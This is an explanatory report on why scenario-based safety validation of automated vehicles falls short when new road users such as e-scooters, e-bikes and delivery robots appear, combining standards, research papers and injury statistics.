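# Automated vehicles and road users nobody foresaw: safety analysis in a changing traffic environment

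## What does it mean that an automated vehicle operates in an open context?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human supervising it. The engineering society SAE International classifies driving automation on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The International Organization for Standardization reproduces this scale in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) and separates the tasks that make up driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering and speed or takes them over, but the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system also watches the road and responds to it, while a person stays ready to step in. At Level 4, a system that cannot finish a trip brings the vehicle into a state of reduced risk without needing a person to step in. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is a Level 4 vehicle. The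 term ADS covers Level 3 and above.

Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. One system might drive only on motorways, another only in certain districts of one city. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so an ODD is a written specification. New United Nations rules require manufacturers to write one. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that it must describe the geography, the roads and the weather, and also "key dynamic elements such as other road users". A manufacturer must therefore commit, before release, to some description of who else will be on the road.

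### Who deals with surprises

A human driver who meets a loose horse on a country road can slow down, watch the animal and work out what to do without a rule about horses. Driver assistance can rely on this ability because a person continuously supervises its limited function, but an ADS cannot. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) at the automotive supplier Bosch point out that the developers and distributors of such a system take over both the driving task and the human operator's responsibility for defusing hazardous situations. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, trace the whole difficulty of proving an ADS safe to this shift.

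Regulators have put the same duty on the manufacturer. Under the first global rules for automated driving, which UN News (2026) reported in June, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring its performance on the road. The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation is to take effect in contracting countries that neither object nor opt out.

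ISO defines "unreasonable" risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. An older standard, ISO 26262, addresses risk from broken parts and software faults. A vehicle can also pose a risk when everything in it works, which ISO 21448 addresses under the name safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. The vehicle cannot handle the sign, even though the camera works and the software runs as written. An unfamiliar kind of road user can cause the same problem.

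### Testing by scenario

The most direct way to show that a vehicle is safe is to drive it and count the crashes, but serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that a low count means little until the distance is enormous. Weber and colleagues estimate that this would take billions of test kilometres under representative conditions before the first sale. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) rejects this approach on grounds of cost and proposes deliberately varying the situations a vehicle meets. Most kilometres are uneventful, so a test programme that skips them should need far fewer. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes scenario-based testing, in which engineers derive tests from a manageable set of scenario classes. This report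 calls that finite set the scenario catalogue.

A scene is a snapshot of the traffic environment, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. A scenario with criteria for passing and failing is a test case. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for scenarios, because the experts who look for hazards need descriptions in sentences, but running a scenario in a simulator requires numbers. A cyclist at a junction can illustrate all three levels.

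A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "an automated car turns right at a city junction while a cyclist to its right rides straight on." Experts write it in an agreed vocabulary of things and relations, and create more scenarios by replacing terms, such as "cyclist" with "pedestrian" or "turns right" with "turns left."

A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. The car and the cyclist might each travel at 10 to 30 km/h, with a sideways gap of 1 to 3 metres between them, and the cyclist might start anywhere from level with the car to 20 metres behind it. In the notation of Neurohr and colleagues, a logical scenario has parameters α₁, …, αₙ with value ranges V₁, …, Vₙ, and its state space is the product V₁ × … × Vₙ. This example has four parameters, so its state space is a four-dimensional box. Engineers can add constraints between the parameters,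 or probabilities that make some regions of the box more likely than others. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system this way, starting from the text of a UN regulation.

A concrete scenario sets one value for each parameter, such as a car at 20 km/h, a cyclist at 18 km/h, a gap of 1.5 metres and a distance of 8 metres from the car back to the cyclist. Engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track and repeat it exactly. If they pick ten values for each of the four parameters, they get 10⁴, or 10,000, concrete scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues warn that any such grid leaves gaps that may contain a dangerous combination. A finer grid narrows the gaps, but it still includes no road users other than the car and the cyclist.

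### What a scenario contains

To keep descriptions comparable, German researchers developed a six-layer model that sorts the contents of a scenario. The model began with four layers in a doctoral thesis and grew to six in PEGASUS, a research project on motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to urban traffic and compares it to a board game. Layers 1 to 3 are the board, Layer 4 contains the pieces and their moves, and Layers 5 and 6 sit above the board and influence what happens on it.

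| Layer | Typical contents | In the cyclist scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Roads, markings, signs, traffic lights | The junction and its cycle lane |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | A hedge at the corner |
| 3. Temporary modifications of Layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree | Roadworks that narrow the cycle lane |
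| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, rolling balls | The car and the cyclist |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, light, icy roads | Drizzle at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Current state of traffic lights, radio messages between vehicles | The light is green |

Road users belong to Layer 4, which includes anything that moves or could move, even parked cars and dustbins. A vehicle invented next year would therefore already have a place in the model. But Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what an observer can physically record, and deliberately leave out goals and expected behaviour. So classifying a new vehicle under Layer 4 does not establish how fast it goes, whether it keeps to the cycle lane, or what its rider does at a red light. Somebody has to find out and record these things separately for each kind of vehicle.

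The UN drafters also have to decide who counts as a road user, even for animals, which are not new to traffic. An annex to their regulation lists behaviours for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures asked them to include animals in the formal definition of "other road users" too. GlobalAutoRegs' report of the session records that some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the question to a later meeting. A related proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the safety case treat children and animals as a separate class, because neither responds predictably to traffic rules or vehicle signals.

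### Known and unknown, hazardous or not

No list of scenarios covers everything that can happen on the road. ISO 21448 allows for this by dividing all scenarios into four groups, based on whether the developers know of them and whether they lead this particular vehicle to behave hazardously. Developers have a different task for each group.

| | Hazardous for this vehicle | Not hazardous for this vehicle |
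|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Test them, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable | Confirm by testing; this group should grow |
| **Unknown** | Search for them, and argue that few enough remain | No harm follows, but nobody can yet point to them as evidence |

A cyclist emerging from behind a parked van is a known scenario, and it is hazardous if the vehicle takes the corner too fast. If the developers design the vehicle to slow down where its view is blocked, the scenario moves to the known, non-hazardous group. A cyclist carrying a large mirror, which reflects the vehicle's laser scanner beam in unexpected directions, might be an unknown hazardous scenario until an engineer thinks of it or a test car records it. Weber and colleagues describe the aim as making both the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough to support an argument that the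 residual risk is acceptable.

Known hazardous scenarios are much easier to address than unknown ones. Engineers can count the known ones and work through them, but they can only infer how many unknown ones there are. Weber and colleagues knew of no commonly accepted method for finding the unknown ones systematically, especially in cities. The ISO document has a chapter on each group. Its 2022 version also has a chapter on the period after release, which the 2019 version lacked.

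### The open context

The unknown group never empties because of the environment. Poddey and colleagues call an unstructured, public, real-world environment an open context. By their definition, it has infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects, so nobody can give a formally complete description of it. It also develops over time, "with so far unseen characteristics and interactions appearing suddenly", for instance after release.

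An open context has infinitely many characteristics, and engineers cannot simply list the relevant ones and ignore the rest, because relevance depends on the vehicle's sensors. Poddey and colleagues give the example of metal structures at the roadside, which can matter a great deal to a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter at all to a car without a heat sensor. Developers therefore always work from a simplified model of the context, based on assumptions about what can be left out, some of which nobody has ever stated. Poddey and colleagues conclude that a complex system in an open context will never be perfectly valid, meaning free of all risk. The realistic goal is freedom from unreasonable risk, and no single check before release can permanently establish even that.

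Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, distinguish between complexity and openness in city traffic. City traffic is complex because it contains a vast number of types of things, each with many properties that may matter. It is also open because new classes, properties and behaviours can emerge quickly and without notice. Westhofen and colleagues consider motorways, unlike cities, restricted and regulated enough for engineers to model in a comparatively short time.

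Complexity and openness call for different kinds of effort, and one can occur without the other. A fenced container terminal may be very complex but nearly closed, because its operator decides which machines enter. Nobody has that control over a public street. In a complex environment, engineers have to list many variants of each kind of road user. Cyclists, for example, may pull child trailers, carry cargo boxes or hold an umbrella in one hand, and they ride at any speed from walking pace upwards. Listing these variants is tedious and has no natural end, but they don't change while the engineers work. In an open environment, new kinds of road user also appear. Rental electric scooters arrived on streets whose traffic researchers had already recorded and classified, and their riders were neither cyclists nor pedestrians.

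Whether a new kind of road user needs its own entry in a traffic model is again a judgement. Westhofen and colleagues ask why a model should distinguish a personal mobility device, such as an e-scooter, from a bicycle. Their answer is that the reason has to come from the safety case. If the two move and brake alike and look alike to the sensors, one entry may be enough. If they differ in a way that affects the risk of a crash, testing an automated vehicle only with bicycles leaves a gap in the safety evidence.

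### Rare, or not there yet

This report uses the term "unseen road user" for any kind of traffic participant absent from the data, lists and tests behind a safety analysis. Some are absent because they are rare, as horse-drawn carriages are in many recordings of city traffic, while others, like the hire scooters missing from older recordings, were not yet on the road. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the other.

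Suppose a test fleet records traffic in a city where a carriage passes the cameras on one day in 200, independently of the day before. The chance that the fleet misses it for n days running is (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which is about 61 per cent after 100 days and below 1 per cent after 1,000. With enough time and money, the fleet will almost certainly record a carriage. For a vehicle that nobody has built yet, the daily probability is zero throughout the recording, so the chance of missing it is (1 − 0)ⁿ, which equals 1 however long the fleet drives. When the vehicle comes on the market, the daily probability jumps, perhaps within weeks, to a value that nobody could have estimated from the recordings.

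Some cases fall in between. A delivery robot may be common in one city and unknown in the next. Developers in the second city would never see it in local recordings, but they could prepare for it by looking abroad. People can also find a new use for an old vehicle, or its riders can develop a new habit. The analysis depends on whether evidence about the road user already existed somewhere when the developers did their work.

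Neurohr and colleagues write that a set of scenario classes for testing that was complete when engineers drew it up may be incomplete by the time the vehicle is deployed. The causes they name are novel objects and vehicles, new traffic regulations, and possible changes in how human drivers behave in response to automated vehicles. ISO's unknown hazardous group includes both a carriage that the test fleet happened to miss and a machine that does not exist yet. Developers shrink that group before release by finding its members, but changes in traffic can enlarge it again at any time, even if the vehicle stays the same.

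## Which new kinds of road user have appeared, and how fast?

The best-documented new road user of the past decade is the electric scooter for hire. A customer unlocks one with a phone, rides it standing up and leaves it near the destination. The first fleet appeared in Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Looking Back at the Shared Mobility Pilot Program*, no local law or permit covered the business at the time. Nine months later, the council approved a 16-month pilot programme (*Santa Monica City Council Approves Shared Mobility Pilot Program*, 2018).

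By then the scooters were spreading to other cities. NACTO, the association of North American city transport departments, counted about 26 formal pilots that began across the United States between July and September 2018. The table combines trip totals from NACTO's *Shared Micromobility in the U.S. and Canada* (2023) with injury estimates from Tark's *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (2026), a staff report of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.

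| Year | Shared e-scooter trips, US and Canada | E-scooter injuries treated in US emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not counted | 10,600 |
| 2018 | 38.5 million | 20,300 |
| 2019 | 87.5 million | 39,100 |
| 2020 | Under 40 million | No reliable estimate |
| 2021 | 65 million | 61,200 |
| 2022 | 58.5 million | 74,800 |

Trips collapsed in the pandemic year and dipped again in 2022, when several companies closed, but have since recovered. InTransition (2025) gives an industry count of 85 million e-scooter trips in North America in 2024. NACTO counted 58 million in its member cities in 2025, 29 per cent more than the year before. The two counts cover different sets of cities, so the lower figure for 2025 does not indicate a decline.

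### Injuries, and how far to trust the counts

Tark estimates 58,400 e-scooter injuries for 2023 and 79,300 for 2024. Both figures are based on a sample of hospitals, and the 2024 estimate has a coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) of 0.29. Under a normal approximation, its 95 per cent interval is roughly 34,000 to 124,000. The 2024 figure is significantly higher than those for 2017 and 2018, but not significantly higher than those from 2019 onwards. The early surge is therefore well established, but the size of the later growth is uncertain.

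Counts of e-scooter injuries depend on what is classed as an e-scooter. Axios' *More kids are getting injured on e-scooters* (2025) reports a different total of nearly 116,000 injuries for 2024, which the consumer site ERideHero calculated from the same hospital data. Part of the difference may come from injuries on other machines. When commission staff followed up 191 cases that hospitals had coded as powered scooters, only 157 involved an e-scooter. The others included mobility scooters, mopeds and unpowered kick scooters.

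Trip counts cover only hired scooters, which accounted for 35 per cent of the 2024 injuries in the commission's follow-up survey. Nobody knows how far privately owned scooters travel. USAFacts' *Are e-bikes dangerous?* (2026) reports that the national travel survey had too few e-scooter responses to support an estimate, so no one can calculate injuries per mile. The rise in injuries may reflect more riding, more dangerous riding or both.

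How often e-scooter riders encounter cars matters most to makers of automated vehicles. Commission staff know of 206 e-scooter deaths from 2017 to 2024, and 140 of them involved a motor vehicle.

German police figures are firmer because they are counts of reported accidents, not extrapolations from a sample. Destatis' *2,155 personal injury accidents with e-scooters in 2020* (2021) covers 2020, the first full year, when e-scooters were involved in 0.8 per cent of all injury accidents. heise online's *E-scooter accidents with personal injury increased by 26.7 percent in 2024* puts the total at 9,425 for 2023 and 11,944 for 2024. NAMPA's *Germany sees 38% jump in e-scooter crashes causing injuries or deaths* (2026) reports about 16,500 for 2025 and a rise in deaths from 27 to 38.

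The trend is the same in Austria and New Zealand. Statistics Austria (2025) counted 1,127 riders injured or killed in the first half of 2025, 31 per cent more than a year earlier. New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC (2026), accepted 3,992 new e-scooter claims in 2025 and 2,781 in the first half of 2026. Doubling the half-year figure would probably overstate the 2026 total, because the first half includes most of the southern summer. For Germany, Rundschau Online's *Kein Grund zum Schulterklopfen* (2026) reports a rise in e-scooter deaths up to the end of August 2026, although total road deaths are expected to fall for the year as a whole.

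### When the law caught up

E-scooters appeared in California before there were rules for them. Germany did not allow them on public roads until a national regulation admitted them on 15 June 2019. The regulation set a top speed of 20 km/h and directed riders to cycle paths where these exist. France added e-scooters to its highway code in October 2019, with a limit of 25 km/h. From July 2020, Britain allowed only hire scooters in approved trials and kept private ones off public roads.

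Whether legislation or the scooters come first matters to a vehicle developer. Anyone following German legislation knew that a new road user was coming, and what its maximum legal speed would be, before the first one appeared, whereas nobody in Santa Monica had that notice. But a legal limit describes only the scooters that comply with it. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) gives 45 km/h as the speed that riders can reach.

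### Bicycles with motors

Electric bicycles spread more slowly than scooters and have killed more people. Clean Energy Wire's *Spread of electric bikes in Germany increases fatal cycling accidents* (2026) reports that 217 e-bike riders died on German roads in 2025, compared with 36 ten years earlier. E-bike riders now make up almost half of all cyclists killed there. In the United States, Tark estimates an average of 6,300 e-bike injuries a year for 2017 to 2021 and 59,200 for 2024. ERideHero estimates about 102,800 for 2025, and the growth rate it reports implies roughly 60,000 for 2024. That is close to the official estimate, so the two counts agree much better for e-bikes than for scooters.

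Many e-bikes are only slightly faster than ordinary bicycles. Under European law, the motor of a standard e-bike must cut out at 25 km/h, but a faster class, which counts as a moped, assists the rider up to 45 km/h. The two can look much the same from a distance. In the American follow-up survey, 15 per cent of injured e-bike riders had been travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) or more.

Cargo bikes are longer and heavier, and may carry children in a box in front of the rider. Good figures on them are lacking. Tark's tables count cargo bike accidents in the e-bike total, not in a separate row.

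### Vehicles with nobody on board

Sidewalk delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals and parcels. Virginia passed the first US state law for them in 2017, limiting them to 50 pounds (23 kg) without cargo and 10 mph (16 km/h). Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows up to 550 pounds (249 kg) and speeds of up to 12 mph (19 km/h) on sidewalks and 25 mph (40 km/h) on some roads, and it classes the robots as pedestrians. The operator Starship Technologies reported more than eight million deliveries by 2025.

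Driverless delivery vans run mainly in China. The retailer JD.com used a small delivery vehicle to supply a hospital in Wuhan in February 2020, during the lockdown. By 2025 the manufacturers Neolix and Zelos each had thousands of vans in service. The vans have a cargo box in place of a driver's cab. They share the road with cars and bicycles and need permission from each city where they operate.

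These totals come from the companies and show little about safety. Tark's report covers scooters, hoverboards and e-bikes, all of which have riders. No comparable national estimate exists for people who trip over a delivery robot or swerve to avoid one.

Robotaxis are also a new kind of road user to everyone else on the road. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 and reported 250,000 paid trips a week in April 2025. A pedestrian at a crossing can't make eye contact with a driver in these cars. Other companies' automated vehicles also have to deal with a robotaxi that may stop in its lane while remote staff work out what it should do.

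People have begun to treat driverless cars differently from other cars. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi, and published instructions. In February 2024, a crowd there set one on fire. Both episodes are well documented, but there are no official statistics on how often people block, test or taunt driverless cars, so it is hard to say whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

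### Four kinds of novelty

These cases differ in what is new about them. The table sorts them into four kinds and lists the properties that changed.

| | New type of object | Known object moving in a new way | New behaviour towards driverless cars | Known type in a new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Delivery robot | E-scooter rider | Person putting a cone on a robotaxi | Hire scooters reaching a city in 2018 |
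| **Shape** | New: a low box without a rider | Close to a standing pedestrian | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| **Speed** | Walking pace up to a local limit | 20 to 25 km/h by law, up to 45 in practice | Unchanged | Varies with local limits |
| **Place on the road** | Sidewalks, crossings, some roads | Carriageway, cycle lane and sidewalk | In the lane, in front of the car | Varies with local streets |
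| **Legal status** | A pedestrian in some states | New class in many countries | Unchanged | Often unsettled on arrival |
| **Rules obeyed** | Pedestrian rules, as programmed | Often a cyclist's rules, not always followed | Deliberately obstructs traffic | Differ from city to city |

One case can belong to more than one kind. A hire scooter arriving in Austin in 2018 was a known type in a new city for anyone who had worked in Santa Monica, but a known object (a standing person) moving in a new way for a developer who had never recorded one.

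A person reviewing recordings will probably notice a delivery robot because it looks unfamiliar. An e-scooter rider is easier to overlook because an existing category seems to fit. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, found that leading detection software classed such riders as pedestrians. A planner that relies on this label would predict a speed of about 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, when a scooter travelling at 25 km/h covers 6.9 metres in that time.

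Human record-keepers also put new road users into old categories. USAFacts found that American death certificates have no code for e-scooters and group these deaths with those of pedestrians. The federal database of fatal crashes puts e-scooters under "personal conveyance", together with wheelchairs and toy wagons. In 2022, e-bikes moved from its moped category to the one for ordinary bicycles. An engineer checking these records for a new kind of road user would see only a slight increase in an old category.

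It is also hard to infer where road users will be from their category. In the commission's survey, 54 per cent of e-scooter injuries in 2024 happened on paved roads and 32 per cent on paved sidewalks. A model that predicts scooters only where they are legally allowed would often be wrong.

### Spread compared with development time

A new car model commonly takes three to five years to develop. An ADS can take longer. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, eleven years before the public service in Phoenix. Suppose a developer recorded traffic in American cities in early 2017, built its scenario catalogue from the recordings and released a vehicle at the start of 2020. The recordings would contain no hire scooters, but by the release date people in the United States and Canada would have taken about 126 million trips on them.

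Doubling times make the cases comparable. A quantity that grows from N₁ to N₂ in t years at a constant percentage rate doubles every t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁) years.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared e-scooter trips, US and Canada | 2018–2019 | 38.5 to 87.5 million | 10 months |
| E-scooter injuries, US | 2017–2019 | 10,600 to 39,100 | 1.1 years |
| E-scooter accidents, Germany | 2020–2025 | 2,155 to 16,500 | 1.7 years |
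| E-bike riders killed, Germany | 2015–2025 | 36 to 217 | 3.9 years |

These growth figures aren't directly comparable, because some count trips and others count injuries or deaths. The German scooter series also starts in a pandemic year, which probably makes its growth look faster. Even so, the speeds differ widely: a developer could have updated the catalogue for e-bikes within an ordinary development cycle, but hire scooters went from nothing to tens of millions of trips in a little over a year.

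Research data appeared even later. In 2021, four years after the first fleet, Apurv and colleagues knew of no benchmark dataset or detection model for e-scooter riders, so they built a dataset from 83 encounters recorded by a camera car and some images from the web. They had missed at least one earlier effort. Gilroy and colleagues describe a system that California Polytechnic State University developed with Santa Monica in 2018 to count people riding on sidewalks. Companies may also have collected private data sooner. The four-year gap is therefore evidence about published research, but only weak evidence about what any particular robotaxi could recognise.

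Official statistics adapted at different speeds. In the American injury database, powered scooters shared a code with powered skateboards until 2020, when they received their own. The German register of severe injuries has recorded e-scooter accidents separately since July 2020, according to *Severe Injuries in E-Scooter Accidents* (2025). The scooters had become legal in Germany about a year earlier.

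Some new kinds of road user also become less common. Hoverboards, the self-balancing boards with two wheels side by side, caused an estimated 27,300 injuries in the United States in 2020 and 10,600 in 2024. Where the location is known, most of those injuries happened at home and few on streets, so rapid sales alone would have been a poor reason to add hoverboards to a scenario catalogue. Developers need to know whether a new machine is entering traffic, but official figures usually do not exist in the early months, when they would be most useful.

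## Why does a fixed set of scenarios lose its force when traffic changes?

A vehicle can pass every test in its scenario catalogue and still be unsafe on a street where traffic has changed. Poddey and colleagues argue that even a careful and correctly executed test programme can support a false belief about safety, because testers usually work from the same simplified picture of traffic as designers.

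### Purpose, context and realisation

The argument starts from three things every developer has to settle: the purpose of the system, the context in which it operates, and its realisation (the technical system itself). The purpose might be automated driving on a motorway, the context German motorways in daytime, and the realisation a car with certain cameras, radar and software. Developers have to settle all three together, because which parts of the context matter depends on the sensors, and what the system must do to fulfil its purpose depends on who else is on the road.

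Poddey and colleagues also distinguish what people expect of a system from what somebody has written down. A city that admits a robotaxi expects it not to hit anyone, while the specification may say that the car yields to pedestrians and cyclists. That covers everyone outside a motor vehicle as long as they are all on foot or on a bicycle. When scooters arrive, the unchanged specification no longer covers everyone the city expects the car to avoid.

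Developers work from a simplified model that covers all three, and this model can be a mental picture, a written requirement or a piece of code. Poddey and colleagues call each step from one description to a more specific one a deduction. If a deduction rests on a false assumption, the new description no longer achieves the purpose of the earlier one, and this difference is the **deductive gap**.

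Verification compares the vehicle with its specification, while validation tests whether it does what people need in real traffic. A vehicle can pass the first and fail the second, and this gap between specification and need underlies many of the risks that SOTIF addresses. Poddey and colleagues stress that such a failure is systematic. A gap in the specification affects every car in the fleet, whereas a random hardware fault affects only one.

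### Why passing the tests can mislead

Poddey and colleagues write T̄ for the developers' model of purpose, context and realisation, and T† for what holds in reality. Engineers usually use T̄ both to derive their tests and to interpret the results. If T̄ contains only pedestrians and cyclists, so do the tests. If the vehicle passes, T̄ seems to have been adequate, but no test in the set could have shown that it wasn't.

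Poddey and colleagues call this a **misleading argument** and consider it much worse than an argument with too little evidence. That ranking seems right, because an engineer with many passed tests has less reason to look for more evidence than one who has too little.

A good record on the road doesn't show that a system will stay safe either, because a system can differ from its developers' model and be safe by chance. A car that mistakes scooter riders for pedestrians may drive safely for months while riders are few and slow. If they become faster or more numerous, the car can become unsafe even though its software and test results haven't changed. Poddey and colleagues think such cases can only be found by observing real traffic, so they want assumption monitors to raise an alarm early. Without these monitors, the first sign may be an accident that the developers can't explain with their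 models.

More detailed work on the same model will not add a road user that the model left out. Large projects refine their description in steps, from T̄₁ to T̄₂ to T̄₃ and so on, and each team builds only on the description it receives. Suppose T̄₁ lists motor vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Later teams can add older pedestrians, heavier bicycles and finer speed steps, but each addition is a variety of something already on the list. To add scooters, someone has to return at least to the level where they were left out, redesign from there and repeat the later steps. Poddey and colleagues therefore consider early omissions particularly troublesome.

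### What a sample can support

A developer may build the catalogue from recorded traffic instead of imagined scenarios. These recordings support a statistical claim only if they are representative, meaning that they accurately reflect the traffic the vehicle will meet.

Let pₖ be the share of encounters in the test data that involve road users of type k, and fₖ the fraction of those encounters that the vehicle handles dangerously. The measured failure rate is the sum of pₖ × fₖ over all types. On the street the shares are qₖ, so the true rate is the sum of qₖ × fₖ. The two rates are guaranteed to be equal only if pₖ = qₖ for every type.

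In a hypothetical data set, 80 per cent of encounters are with pedestrians and 20 per cent are with cyclists. The vehicle fails in 1 per million encounters with pedestrians and 2 per million with cyclists, so the measured failure rate is 1.2 per million. Scooter riders then begin to account for 1 per cent of encounters, and the vehicle fails in one of every thousand encounters with them. The true rate is now 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11.2 per million, which is about nine times the measured rate. Doubling the number of recordings from the earlier traffic would narrow the margin of error around 1.2 but would not move the estimate towards 11.2.

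Partly for this reason, Poddey and colleagues reject proving safety just by driving a "magic number" of miles, though they still accept statistics alongside other evidence. Neurohr and colleagues say that drawing scenarios from data requires experts to argue that the recording locations represent the operational design domain, and that everything relevant must have left traces in the recordings. A type of machine that first goes on sale after the recordings were made has left no traces in them, which also limits any statistical estimate of what the sample missed.

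The mismatch can be large in public driving data. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) examined more than 90,000 people in six widely used image collections. Users of personal mobility vehicles, including e-scooter riders, were extremely underrepresented, as were children and wheelchair users. The shortage of scooters is partly due to the age of the images, since three of the six collections use images first published between 2012 and 2016, before the first e-scooter hire fleet in Santa Monica. The oldest collection, KITTI, is by far the most used, according to the paper. Its images come from Karlsruhe and its surroundings and may well be a fair sample of traffic there in 2012.

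Even a set of scenarios that covers the ODD perfectly may miss conditions that arise on the road. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out that a vehicle must cope with the conditions it actually encounters, which may differ from those its makers designed it for. They leave it to future research to measure how well the ODD covers the actual conditions.

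### A standing rider followed through the analysis

Suppose the developer who recorded traffic in early 2017 has a catalogue with three classes of road user: motor vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. By the time the vehicle enters service, the city is full of hire scooters. A rider standing upright comes out from behind a parked van on the right and crosses the road. The developer is invented, but published datasets and experiments show that most of these steps are realistic.

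| Step | What happens to the rider | Check that the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Has no class | Everyone in the recordings fits a class |
| Labels | Annotators mark a pedestrian | Annotators agree with one another |
| Detector | Software reports a pedestrian | It finds enough of the people in the test images |
| Motion prediction | Software forecasts walking | Forecasts match recorded pedestrians and cyclists |
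| Test selection | Appears in no test | Tests cover 100 per cent of the catalogue |
| Safety case | Appears in no claim | Evidence supports every claim |

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the list of things in a vehicle's context determines which labels its training data must have. If the list lacks scooters, annotators have to put their riders under another label. The instructions of the labelling company Scale AI place people on scooters under "pedestrian with object". They also have a "wheeled pedestrian" class that includes non-motorised scooters and excludes motor scooters, so it is unclear where an electric stand-up scooter belongs. Waymo labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images of its public research dataset, although this does not show what its own cars can recognise.

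People can identify e-scooter riders fairly easily when they have a label for them. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) presents a Swedish dataset with a separate "e-scooterist" class, for which three annotators independently labeled 258 images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.94 for e-scooterists and 0.81 for pedestrians. High agreement shows that people applied a scheme consistently, but not that the scheme has the right classes. Annotators under the 2017 scheme might agree just as well, because they would all follow the same instruction to label these riders "pedestrian".

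A distinction can also get lost after it is recorded. The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, has a "personal mobility" label, and the *data card nuScenes* lists 395 boxes with it, against 208,240 for adult pedestrians. For its detection contest, *nuScenes* (2020) merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Personal mobility became "void", so a detector that misses every such person loses no points. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) praises the broad list of classes for letting users focus on rare ones, but this helps only developers who go back to the full list, because tuning a detector against the contest score cannot recover the class.

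Apurv and colleagues tested a standard detector, YOLOv3, on images containing 171 scooter riders and 985 other people. It found 140 of the riders (82 per cent) and 622 of the others (63 per cent). Riders may have been closer to the camera on average, so they are not necessarily easier to detect. But a developer who checks only how many people the software finds would see no problem with riders.

Labelling a scooter rider as a pedestrian becomes dangerous when the planner predicts that the rider will move at walking speed, which averages 1.3 metres per second in nuScenes. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Mathew, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an encounter in Indianapolis in which the scooter travelled at 4.0 to 4.8 metres per second.

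Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 km/h, 9 metres from the crossing point, when the rider appears 3 metres to the side of its path. A pedestrian would take 2.3 seconds to reach that path, and a car 5 metres long would have passed after 1.7 seconds, so driving on looks acceptable. But a rider moving at 4.5 metres per second is in the path from 0.7 to about 1.3 seconds, so the car hits the rider when it arrives after 1.1 seconds.

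Immediate braking would have prevented this. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 7.5 metres. A good tracker will soon measure the rider's speed and correct the forecast, but if that takes another 0.3 seconds, only 6.5 metres remain. A car tuned to brake cautiously would also brake for a pedestrian here, so the label matters most in a car tuned to avoid unnecessary stops.

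*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the ratio of verified volume to total volume. The total volume is the product of the widths of all continuous ranges, such as speed and distance, and the number of options for each discrete parameter, such as type of road user. If a crossing scenario includes two types, pedestrian and cyclist, and engineers verify both throughout their ranges, coverage is 100 per cent. If they then add a third type with the same ranges, the same tests cover only 67 per cent. Until they add it, the developer's score stays at 100 per cent, because the total also leaves out the missing type.

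Counting descriptive tags instead of volumes has the same weakness. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that experts choose the tags, so the method cannot detect unknown scenarios that the tags don't cover. Mathew and colleagues report that traditional test scenarios for vulnerable road users include scooters only occasionally.

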